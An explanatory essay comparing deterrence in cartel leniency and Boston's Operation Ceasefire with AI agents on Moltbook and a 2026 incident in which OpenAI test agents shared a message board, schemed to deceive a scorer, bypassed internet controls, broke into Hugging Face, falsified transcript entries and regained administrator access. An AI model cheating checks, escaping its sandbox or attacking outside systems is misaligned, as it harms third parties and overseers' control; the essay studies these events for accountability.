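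One explanation is that there are fewer cartels to report, but Lapenta considers this too optimistic. He cites studies suggesting that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has hardly changed in decades, though these studies rest on strong assumptions.

Confessing may also have become more expensive. Immunity from fines doesn't protect a firm from its customers' lawsuits, and a firm that has confessed rarely appeals, so it is often the first that customers can sue. Britain's competition authority has proposed fully shielding the first firm to confess from such claims. According to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026), the European Commission firmly opposes this. Lawsuits can't fully explain the drop in leniency applications, which also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed.

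A third possibility is that authorities came to rely on confessions and investigated less themselves. In a 2017 survey, the EU attributed 80 per cent of its detected cartels to leniency. Firms have less reason to confess if they notice that the authorities find little without a confession. In the worked example, the expected fine would shrink and the threshold would fall back towards 0.57.

That danger may be growing in the United States. Buckland, Fresquez and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global Cartel Forecast*, report that American cartel fines came to only $6 million in 2025, nearly $3 billion less than a decade earlier, and that more than 4,000 people left the Justice Department that year. The loss of staff is stronger evidence than the fall in fines, since a single year's fines depend heavily on which cases finish. The Department has started paying informants, and made its first award,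 of $1 million, in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* notes that this could also push companies to confess before an employee reports them. In Europe, the Commission's director for cartels, Maria Jaspers, called leniency applications "healthy" that month (Hirst (2026), in *No-poach, information exchange, non-price collusion are on EU cartel radar, Jaspers says*).

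Nobody knows how many cartels these efforts miss. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) estimates that Peru's competition authority has an 18 to 31 per cent chance of catching a given cartel each year, which is high by international standards. At the central estimate of 25 per cent, about one cartel in four would escape detection for five years. But the model was fitted to cartels that the authority had caught, and those it never catches may be much better at hiding.

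### Boston's warning to its gangs

Killings are much easier to count than cartels. In the early 1990s, about 44 people aged 24 or under were killed in Boston each year. Researchers working with the police found that about 60 gangs were involved in at least 60 per cent of these killings. The gangs had about 1,300 members, less than 1 per cent of the city's young people. Local police, probation officers and youth workers knew many of these members by name.

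Operation Ceasefire began calling gang members to meetings in May 1996. Officials told them that the shooting had to stop, but did not demand that the gangs disband. If anyone in a gang shot someone, the authorities would use every legal means against all its members. They would serve old warrants, enforce probation conditions strictly, break up street drug sales and bring federal charges, which carried long sentences. Youth workers, and later clergy, offered help to anyone who wanted a way out.

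One gang, the Intervale Posse, kept shooting. In August 1996 police and federal agents arrested more than a dozen of its members, and officials then told the other gangs the reason for the arrests.

Because the threat applied to the whole group, a young man who wanted revenge for an insult now had friends who stood to lose their income or their freedom if he took it. Gang members also carried guns because they were afraid of each other. Since rival gangs had received the same warning, holding back was a little less dangerous.

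Punishing people because a friend fired a gun is uncomfortably close to collective punishment. Each person could be charged only for things they had done, such as selling drugs or breaking probation, but whether the authorities pursued those offences depended on what somebody else did. Ceasefire is easier to defend as a way of deciding which offences to pursue first than as a way of assigning blame for a shooting.

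### How much did Ceasefire achieve?

In a 2001 evaluation, Anthony Braga, David Kennedy and two colleagues estimated that Ceasefire was associated with a 63 per cent fall in youth homicides, from about 3.5 a month to 1.3. In most other large American cities, they found no fall that clearly matched this timing.

Critics had several reasons for doubt. The programme covered the whole city, so no part of Boston could serve as an untreated comparison. Youth killings there had peaked in 1990, and violence was falling across the country. Some of the evaluators had also helped to design the programme. In 2005 Richard Rosenfeld and two co-authors compared Boston with other large cities. They found signs that youth gun killings had fallen more sharply in Boston, but there were too few deaths to support a strong conclusion. Gang violence rose again after the programme lapsed in about 2000, as one would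 expect if the threat had been working, but the rise doesn't prove that it had.

Other cities copied the approach, now known as focused deterrence, and the evidence from them is better than any from Boston. An earlier review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021), found 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. The College of Policing's assessment of the research for British police, *Focused deterrence strategies*, warns that weaker designs produced more favourable results. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) has since expanded the review to 50 evaluations. On average, crime fell by 23 per cent compared with the control groups, but by 16 per cent in the nine randomised trials.

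The smaller figure is the safer estimate, and it makes Boston's 63 per cent look either unusually successful or partly lucky. Braga led both the new review and the original evaluation, but the randomised trials leave less room for a researcher's hopes to influence the result. The largest reductions came from programmes aimed at gun violence by gangs, the problem Ceasefire was designed to address. Braga and colleagues also report that cities often struggle to run such programmes as planned or to keep them going. The trials don't show how much of the benefit came from the threats and how much from the offers of help.

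### Would it work on an AI system or a firm in a race?

Leniency and Ceasefire both depend on authorities who can identify the people they want to influence. Those people must know the rule, believe the threat and have a better option than breaking the rule. A cartel member can confess and go back to competing, and a gang member can put his gun away and keep his friends.

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated markets, monitoring and penalties curbed collusion among AI models where instructions alone had not. This is encouraging, but the models were trying to earn profits, which the penalties reduced. A fine wouldn't deter a system whose goals don't depend on money. The threat of shutdown may deter a system that can pursue its goal only while running, but it also gives that system a reason to hide what it is doing.

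Culprits are also harder to identify, and if a developer shuts down one copy of a misbehaving program, another copy may carry on. Unlike a gang member, that copy may never get information about the punishment unless someone retrains it or tells it.

Leniency might not turn the copies against each other either. In the worked example, a firm gains 8 in the first period by cheating because its profit is separate from its partner's. Two copies of one system that want the same outcome have no separate gains, so neither benefits from betraying the other. An offer of immunity is more likely to work on systems whose goals conflict, though a developer would have to know those goals to make an offer worth accepting.

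A firm racing its rivals to build more powerful AI is much easier to identify. It has an address, executives and money to lose. But it may have no safe alternative, because if it slows down alone, it may lose the race. A firm that expects the winner to take everything will give little weight to a fine it might pay years later. A clear rule would help only if its rivals faced the same rule and the same chance of being caught. Boston's gangs were in a similar position, and officials there warned rival gangs too.

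## Moltbook in 2026: apparent AI behaviour traced largely to people

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, it was hard to tell who was responsible for a post, whereas Boston's officials knew by name many of the gang members they warned. A program might have written the post unprompted, a person might have told the program what to write, or a person might have typed it. Within days, accounts were claiming to be conscious, founding religions and calling for the end of humanity. Many people thought this behaviour had emerged without anyone planning it. Researchers have since traced much of it to people, though the best-known method for doing so is less reliable than its results suggest.

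### Who was behind the agents

Moltbook is a discussion site that looks like Reddit. Its users are agents, language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by posting on a website, and officially people could only watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that starts an agent on a schedule and gives it text files describing its personality, memories and tasks.

One agent announced a Church of Molt, whose followers called themselves Crustafarians. Storyboard18's *Moltbook explained* quotes a message in which the agent's owner said the agent had built the religion while he slept and he woke up to 43 prophets. Other agents proposed a language humans could not follow.

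The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. But these ownership figures don't show who wrote the posts, because owners could leave their agents to run by themselves, and most registered agents probably never posted.

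Ning Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the site. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that many viral comments came from people posing as bots.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a report by 10a Labs, describes 5,295 posts on 31 January with the slogan "No more humans". Two accounts, probably run by one operator, posted them, 4,999 in a single minute. Hostility was otherwise rare. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 21 pro-human posts for every anti-human one, though their archive or keywords evidently missed most of those 5,295 posts.

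### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Li, of Tsinghua University, looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. OpenClaw starts each agent at regular intervals, a cycle called the heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent reads the site, may post, and then goes dormant until the next one. An owner who tells the agent to post immediately breaks that rhythm.

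For every account with at least five posts, Li measured the gaps between posts, leaving out any shorter than a second. He ignored comments because an agent may reply as soon as someone mentions it. He then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. He treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

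Two invented agents each post five times between 8 a.m. and midnight:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 08:00, 12:00, 17:00, 21:00, 00:00 | 08:00, 08:30, 09:00, 10:00, 00:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 |
| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Squared distances from the mean | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 12.25, 12.25, 9, 100 |
| Standard deviation (square root of their average) | 0.71 | 5.78 |
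| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.44 |

Agent A looks autonomous. Agent B looks as if somebody used it over breakfast and again before bed.

Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in his data had posted often enough to classify. Of those, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

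He also searched for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion came from irregular accounts, and the first on hostility to humans came from an account in the middle range. He could not classify the accounts that first mentioned secret languages or wrote about "my human", a phrase that Moltbook's instructions had suggested.

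That result is weaker than it sounds, because so few accounts counted as autonomous. If the four classified originators had been drawn at random, there would have been a 51 per cent chance (0.847⁴) that none looked autonomous.

Li adds that all six themes became less common after an outage in early February, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Hostile content fell most, from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts. This fits his view that people had been keeping the themes going, but the novelty may also have worn off. The "my human" theme also fell almost fourfold, though he does not attribute it to individual owners.

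### Other reasons for irregular timing

An agent can post irregularly even when nobody is prompting it. If it wakes every four hours and posts after a random half of those wake-ups, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will be about √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, which is in Li's middle range. If it posts after only one wake-up in ten, the coefficient rises to about 0.95.

The philosopher Holly Lewis lists more mundane causes in *Autoreflection* (2026): an owner may shut his laptop or run out of credit with the company that supplies the model, or the site may limit how often an agent can connect. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes researchers who ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes. When sessions hit such limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

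The outage may also have distorted the results. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour break and ten times after it, would have a coefficient of 1.46 and count as human-influenced because of a single gap that its owner did not cause. Li describes no correction for this. When he looked only at short periods after the restart, between 39 and 48 per cent of active accounts seemed autonomous. Those figures may be too high, because short periods give an agent less time to become irregular. Even so, the 54.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many accounts people were steering.

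Regular timing does not rule out human direction either. An owner can write "persuade other agents to join my religion" in the personality file and let the agent run on its schedule. *When Agents Talk* stresses that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs and topics. Li's method could at best detect an owner who keeps intervening, and would miss one who gave all the instructions at the start.

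### Did anything confirm the timing test?

Li compared the timing results with two other possible signs of human involvement. One was post content, such as advertising or language suggesting that the agent had just completed a task. The other was the owner's X account, which might have no followers or a machine-generated name. Both had almost no association with the timing results. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in each comparison.

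Li suggests that the three signs pick up different kinds of human involvement. If so, they can't confirm one another. He accepts this and acknowledges that he had no set of posts whose true origin he knew. He relies mainly on the outage for validation.

When Moltbook came back, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. Li does not explain why the overall figure differs from 54.8 per cent. He concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But the site had reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect every agent, including those that ran on a schedule. An early return is evidence that the owner was attentive, but the owner may or may not have told the agent what to write.

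Li's account of the outage is also inconsistent. Elsewhere he writes that scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no manual reconnection. He says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times he gives are about 68 hours apart. His data include 101 comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and Lewis cites posts from that day. Li wrote the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and he warns that errors may remain. These problems leave his main test without sound validation, though they don't show that the irregular accounts were autonomous.

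### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The clearest evidence of central control comes from four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Li found that they wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of all the comments he had collected up to 5 February. He also found 877 posts on which at least two of them had commented, typically 12 seconds apart. Nearly all their comments with usable timestamps were posted on 5 February.

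Four independent agents would be unlikely to follow one another around a website like that, so one script, or several copies of it, was probably working through a list of posts. The comments were more varied than a typical account's, so a language model may well have written them. It is reasonable to infer that a person set up the operation, since people have long run such bot farms on ordinary social networks.

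In this case, Li treats mechanical timing as evidence of human direction, whereas his main test treats regular timing as evidence of autonomy. Both readings can be right, because a person can direct a machine that acts at regular intervals, so regular timing alone cannot establish who is in charge.

Zhang and colleagues report that three of the four accounts also wrote three of the site's four highest-scoring posts. The posts urged agents to awaken and break free, and each had between 585,000 and 731,000 points. Zhang and colleagues counted only 27,269 agents on the site, so most of the points must have come from mass-registered accounts or a flaw in the voting system. Another agent had published working code that exploited such a flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* drew the same conclusion about an agent that declared itself king and received 316,416 votes, apparently to promote a cryptocurrency.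 The top posts were therefore probably not a reliable guide to the most popular ideas among AI agents.

The four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5 per cent. In his summary Li credits an intervention by the platform, but he never describes one. He may mean the puzzle that agents had to solve before posting. *When Agents Talk* dates this puzzle to early February and says people could get round it. The operator may also have stopped. Part of the fall may come from Li's sampling. After 5 February he collected comments mainly from busy posts, and the four accounts had favoured posts with few votes.

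The platform may have removed them, but they were not the only ones. On 5 February an account called ClaudeOpenBot posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours. As with the booter websites, closing the largest operation would have left smaller ones running.

### Patterns that nobody seems to have planned

AI agents can coordinate without human direction, as OpenAI's test agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, so people may not have been behind everything on Moltbook. Lewis examined three agents that posted faster than anyone could type. One of them, void_watcher, answered three comments within about a second, three minutes after they appeared, and each reply was specific to its comment.

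She also gives reason to doubt one of Li's origin stories. The first post he matched to consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. He thought such sophisticated writing suggested a human author, but language models produce it easily. The post seems to be by Dominus, an agent that on the same night posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one.

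Ideas also spread between agents. AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household, wrote about *isnād*, the chain of people who passed down a saying of Muhammad. Scholars check this chain to judge whether the saying is authentic. Another agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to checking software for tampering. By 8 February, 4,618 posts and comments from other accounts had used the word, and 69 per cent of them named neither agent. It seems unlikely that anyone planned this.

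People still influenced what these agents wrote about. AI-Noon's owner had given it prayer reminders and religious teachings. Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the app it preferred came from its owner.

Larger studies found social patterns across the whole site. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many votes, adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others broke them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and found many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. Zhang and colleagues saw forms of government, trade and religion appear within five days, but they thought the interaction hollow because only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents in contact had replied to each other. *Does Socialization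 Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found that the agents' social dynamics differed starkly from those of humans.

These findings are compatible with extensive human steering. Someone may start a religion as a joke or to sell a cryptocurrency, and hundreds of agents may then elaborate on it without further instructions. Activity peaked during North American and European working hours, which suggests that many owners ran their agents while at their desks. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) could not determine from two months of data whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated, so any site-wide pattern may mix all three.

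### Acting without knowing who wrote what

Moltbook could act against the bot farm without settling any of this, because the accounts were flooding the site whoever was in charge of them. Wiz had found no limit on how fast one person could register agents, so an operator who lost four accounts could quickly create more. Honest vote counting and limits on registration would have made each new account less useful to the operator.

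Blaming a particular person for a particular post needs better evidence, such as the owner's prompts and the agent's personality file, which are normally on the owner's computer or a rented one. For example, Li classed the account that founded Crustafarianism as irregular, and Astral Codex Ten suspected human help. The owner may be telling the truth about having been asleep, but he could have asked his agent beforehand to start a religion.

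## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

On Moltbook, readers could seldom tell whether an agent or its owner was responsible for a post. Investigators had much better evidence about the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

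### From a request for help to an attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. After the attack, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how, from 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, each in its own isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox.

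Many agents got stuck, and some found they could leave each other messages on an internal service they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help, which started the main message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained a code and fail them for cheating, so they began large joint projects to deceive it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. They bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, and early on 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. Others copied it, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

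It gained the agents nothing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the specified way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

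The agents with impossible tasks also had a common interest, because a trick that fooled the scorer would work for all of them. An agent lost little by sharing what it found and, unlike a member of a price-fixing cartel, had almost nothing to gain by betraying the others. OpenAI had also given some of them enough computing time to run for days, and agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the board.

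OpenAI had unintentionally tested what happens when a board disappears. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the same internal service since May. They overloaded it on 4 July, and the old messages were lost when OpenAI rebuilt it. The tests resumed on the evening of 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. Some agents had set up a smaller board about five hours before another agent founded the main one, and the founder did not know about it. If the founder had never run, another agent would probably have built something similar.

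The model may also have picked up the habit in training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model behind most of the agents was in training while the earlier board existed. It had also been trained to persist and to work with other agents. A different model might have taken longer to start a board, or given up.

The test conditions mattered too. OpenAI later repeated the tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed and ran this evaluation itself, after the attack. If the result holds up, much the same agents would have done far less harm under those conditions.

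### The founder, the organiser and the attack's coordinators

Some individual agents nevertheless had a lot of influence. Within a few hours of the founder's request for help, more than 50 agents had joined the board. The founder was also the first to suggest looking for a way to get at private data on Hugging Face. Two days later, the agent that took up this suggestion found the way in.

On the morning of 9 July an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and much more computing time. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became the board's leading organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of the board's total while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that came from the organiser, directly or through other agents. Because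 the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent, but even 15 per cent is high for one agent among hundreds. Ballester and colleagues' key-player measure is meant to capture this kind of indirect influence.

But most of the organiser's assignments concerned ways to deceive the scorer. It was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and it seems to have lost interest when the intrusion found nothing it could use. The main coordinators were other agents, above all JAN183411, which extended the intrusion on the afternoon of 11 July and then assigned other agents to different parts of it. The 10 per cent and the 9 in 30 therefore can't show that one agent directed the attack.

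Some messages clearly changed what other agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. In another exchange, an agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent.

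But the coordinators' authority had limits. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Most agents that joined the attack also had their own reasons. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
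| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining access that could be useful later | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all wanted to learn about the scorer. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully. An agent could also follow the coordinators without an assignment, by reading on the board that Hugging Face looked promising.

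More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. Some refused, and a few wrote that the attack was unethical. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The impossible tasks explain well why so many agents wanted to cheat and why hundreds were ready to join within hours, but not why the cheating turned into an attack on Hugging Face. The founder's suggestion and one agent's discovery explain that better.

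### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 1.30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. They included all the agents the researchers had identified as central coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

This doesn't prove that removing the coordinators broke the attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 agents are attacking, 10 of them coordinators, and each agent sends 20 messages an hour, or 10,000 in total. Something then stops 300 agents, including all 10 coordinators. If the other 200 carry on as before, they send 4,000 messages an hour, a 60 per cent fall due entirely to there being fewer agents. If they send only 2,500, losing the coordinators may explain the further fall, but the 200 also have fewer discoveries by other agents to build on, and they may have decided that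 the target is useless.

In the real case, the agents had found little at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer, which Wijk and colleagues think partly explains the decline. No one outside OpenAI seems to know what ended so many runs. Wijk and colleagues suspect an unexpected outside process, because the agents had not been discussing when their computing time would run out. Whatever ended those runs may also have disrupted the surviving agents.

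Some of the surviving agents kept going. Later on 12 July, one downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. On 13 July, as Hugging Face was locking the agents out, other survivors broke into OpenAI's internal service again and gained administrator access. Similarly, the drug traffickers in Dell's study moved to other routes when a crackdown closed one.

To test properly whether the coordinators mattered, researchers could stop only the coordinators in one run of a closed simulation and the same number of ordinary agents in another, then compare what the remaining agents did. Until someone does this, the events of 12 July are weak evidence that the coordinators mattered and almost no evidence of how quickly others would have replaced them.

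### How much the outside researchers could see

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, to analyse only events between 7 and 13 July, though they also looked briefly at late June. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. The researchers had already proposed similar versions of six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The review's scope excluded the agents' training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove anything that was not public. The researchers say that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

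They spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They found that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but subtler falsification would have been harder to spot.

No team could have read that much material in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on AI to analyse it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They warn that it made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. They could not rule out that it had lied. These problems particularly weaken the evidence about coordinators, since so much of it came from tracing messages with the model's help.

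The researchers took no payment, though they accepted free computing that they value at about $400,000. In an unusually frank disclosure, they say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The report probably gives a reliable account of what the agents did and almost no information about what OpenAI's managers did.

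### What OpenAI missed

The main source on the managers is OpenAI. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage on 4 July, security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They closed the routes they knew of and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

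OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Some of their colleagues evidently knew about it. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

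Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. In the technical report, it says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the shorter public account it says they "should have".

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

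### What OpenAI stopped and what it redesigned

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it had reported stopping all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, and it locked their files away. Six days later it found and shut down one more version that was still running. OpenAI had never planned to release these models, so no customer lost anything. It did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale with more safeguards than the test agents had.

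The company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while some smaller work was slowly resuming.

The longer-term changes are mostly structural. OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes and restricting their internet access. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during any training or testing in which the model has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. New training is meant to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

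An episode on 20 September suggests the changes had helped only in part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's allegation that an agent in training escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with more than a week in July, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is true, OpenAI had become much better at noticing trouble than at stopping it, though it may not have classed this alert among the most severe.

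### Attorneys general, a senator and two lawsuits

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, they also told it to "cease and desist" from the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the company may have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws.

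OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym two weeks earlier, so the demand to stop testing was mainly a demand not to resume too soon. That is sensible, but a permanent ban would be harder to defend, because developers use such tests to find out what a model can do before they release it.

Alabama opened its own investigation on 24 August (*US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, Reuters, 2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, began a federal inquiry. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley demanded internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions, and accused OpenAI of giving the outside researchers too little information. He also asked the company's chief executive who is liable "when AI goes rogue". OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively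 and published a detailed report.

Two more states used subpoenas, which compel a company to hand over evidence. California served one in October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's subpoena on 2 November, a year after the state had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

A public interest law group filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. The group's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

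California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safety, and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that harms a whole community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety and dismisses talk of "rogue AI systems run amok".

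According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Most of these incidents may not have been attacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, about what the outside researchers spent on computing. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

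OpenAI's spokesman responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office.

### Agents, model, managers or firm?

The agents were culprits, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Stopping them was plainly right, and doing so on 10 July would have been more useful than on 20 July. But each agent was a temporary run, and most of those involved had ended by the time OpenAI understood the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service.

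Locking away a model stops every copy that the developer can find, which no police force can do to a gang. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, so it was an obvious one to lock away. That percentage doesn't show that the model was especially prone to such behaviour, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in too, and the agents of 19 July ran on a third model. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training, which had sometimes rewarded it. If the training stayed the same, the next model could well learn to cheat too.

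As for the managers, the obvious decision to examine is the advice on 27 June not to stop the test. Sanders would ask whether anyone acting responsibly in that position would have done the same. OpenAI has not published enough to answer that. The staff on call had seen agents probing an internal network, and the attack on an outside company was still two weeks away. Somebody also decided to run these tests without the monitors, and somebody approved the restart on 7 July. Thompson's point about the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 applies here, because without establishing who knew what, nobody can tell whether the fault lay in one person's judgement or in how the company passed on warnings. The subpoenas and Hawley's questions could produce that evidence. Dismissing an on-call engineer before then would mostly teach the others not to put their doubts in writing.

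That leaves OpenAI, which seems to me the right main target. Impossible tasks, a shared service and days of computing time were structural causes of what the agents did, since they would have pushed almost any persistent agent toward the same behavior. But OpenAI chose these conditions, except for the faulty tasks, which it took from others. Whether the conditions count as structure or as deliberate acts depends on whether one looks from inside the company or from outside it. Bonta takes the outside view in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, where he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company chose to test its models.

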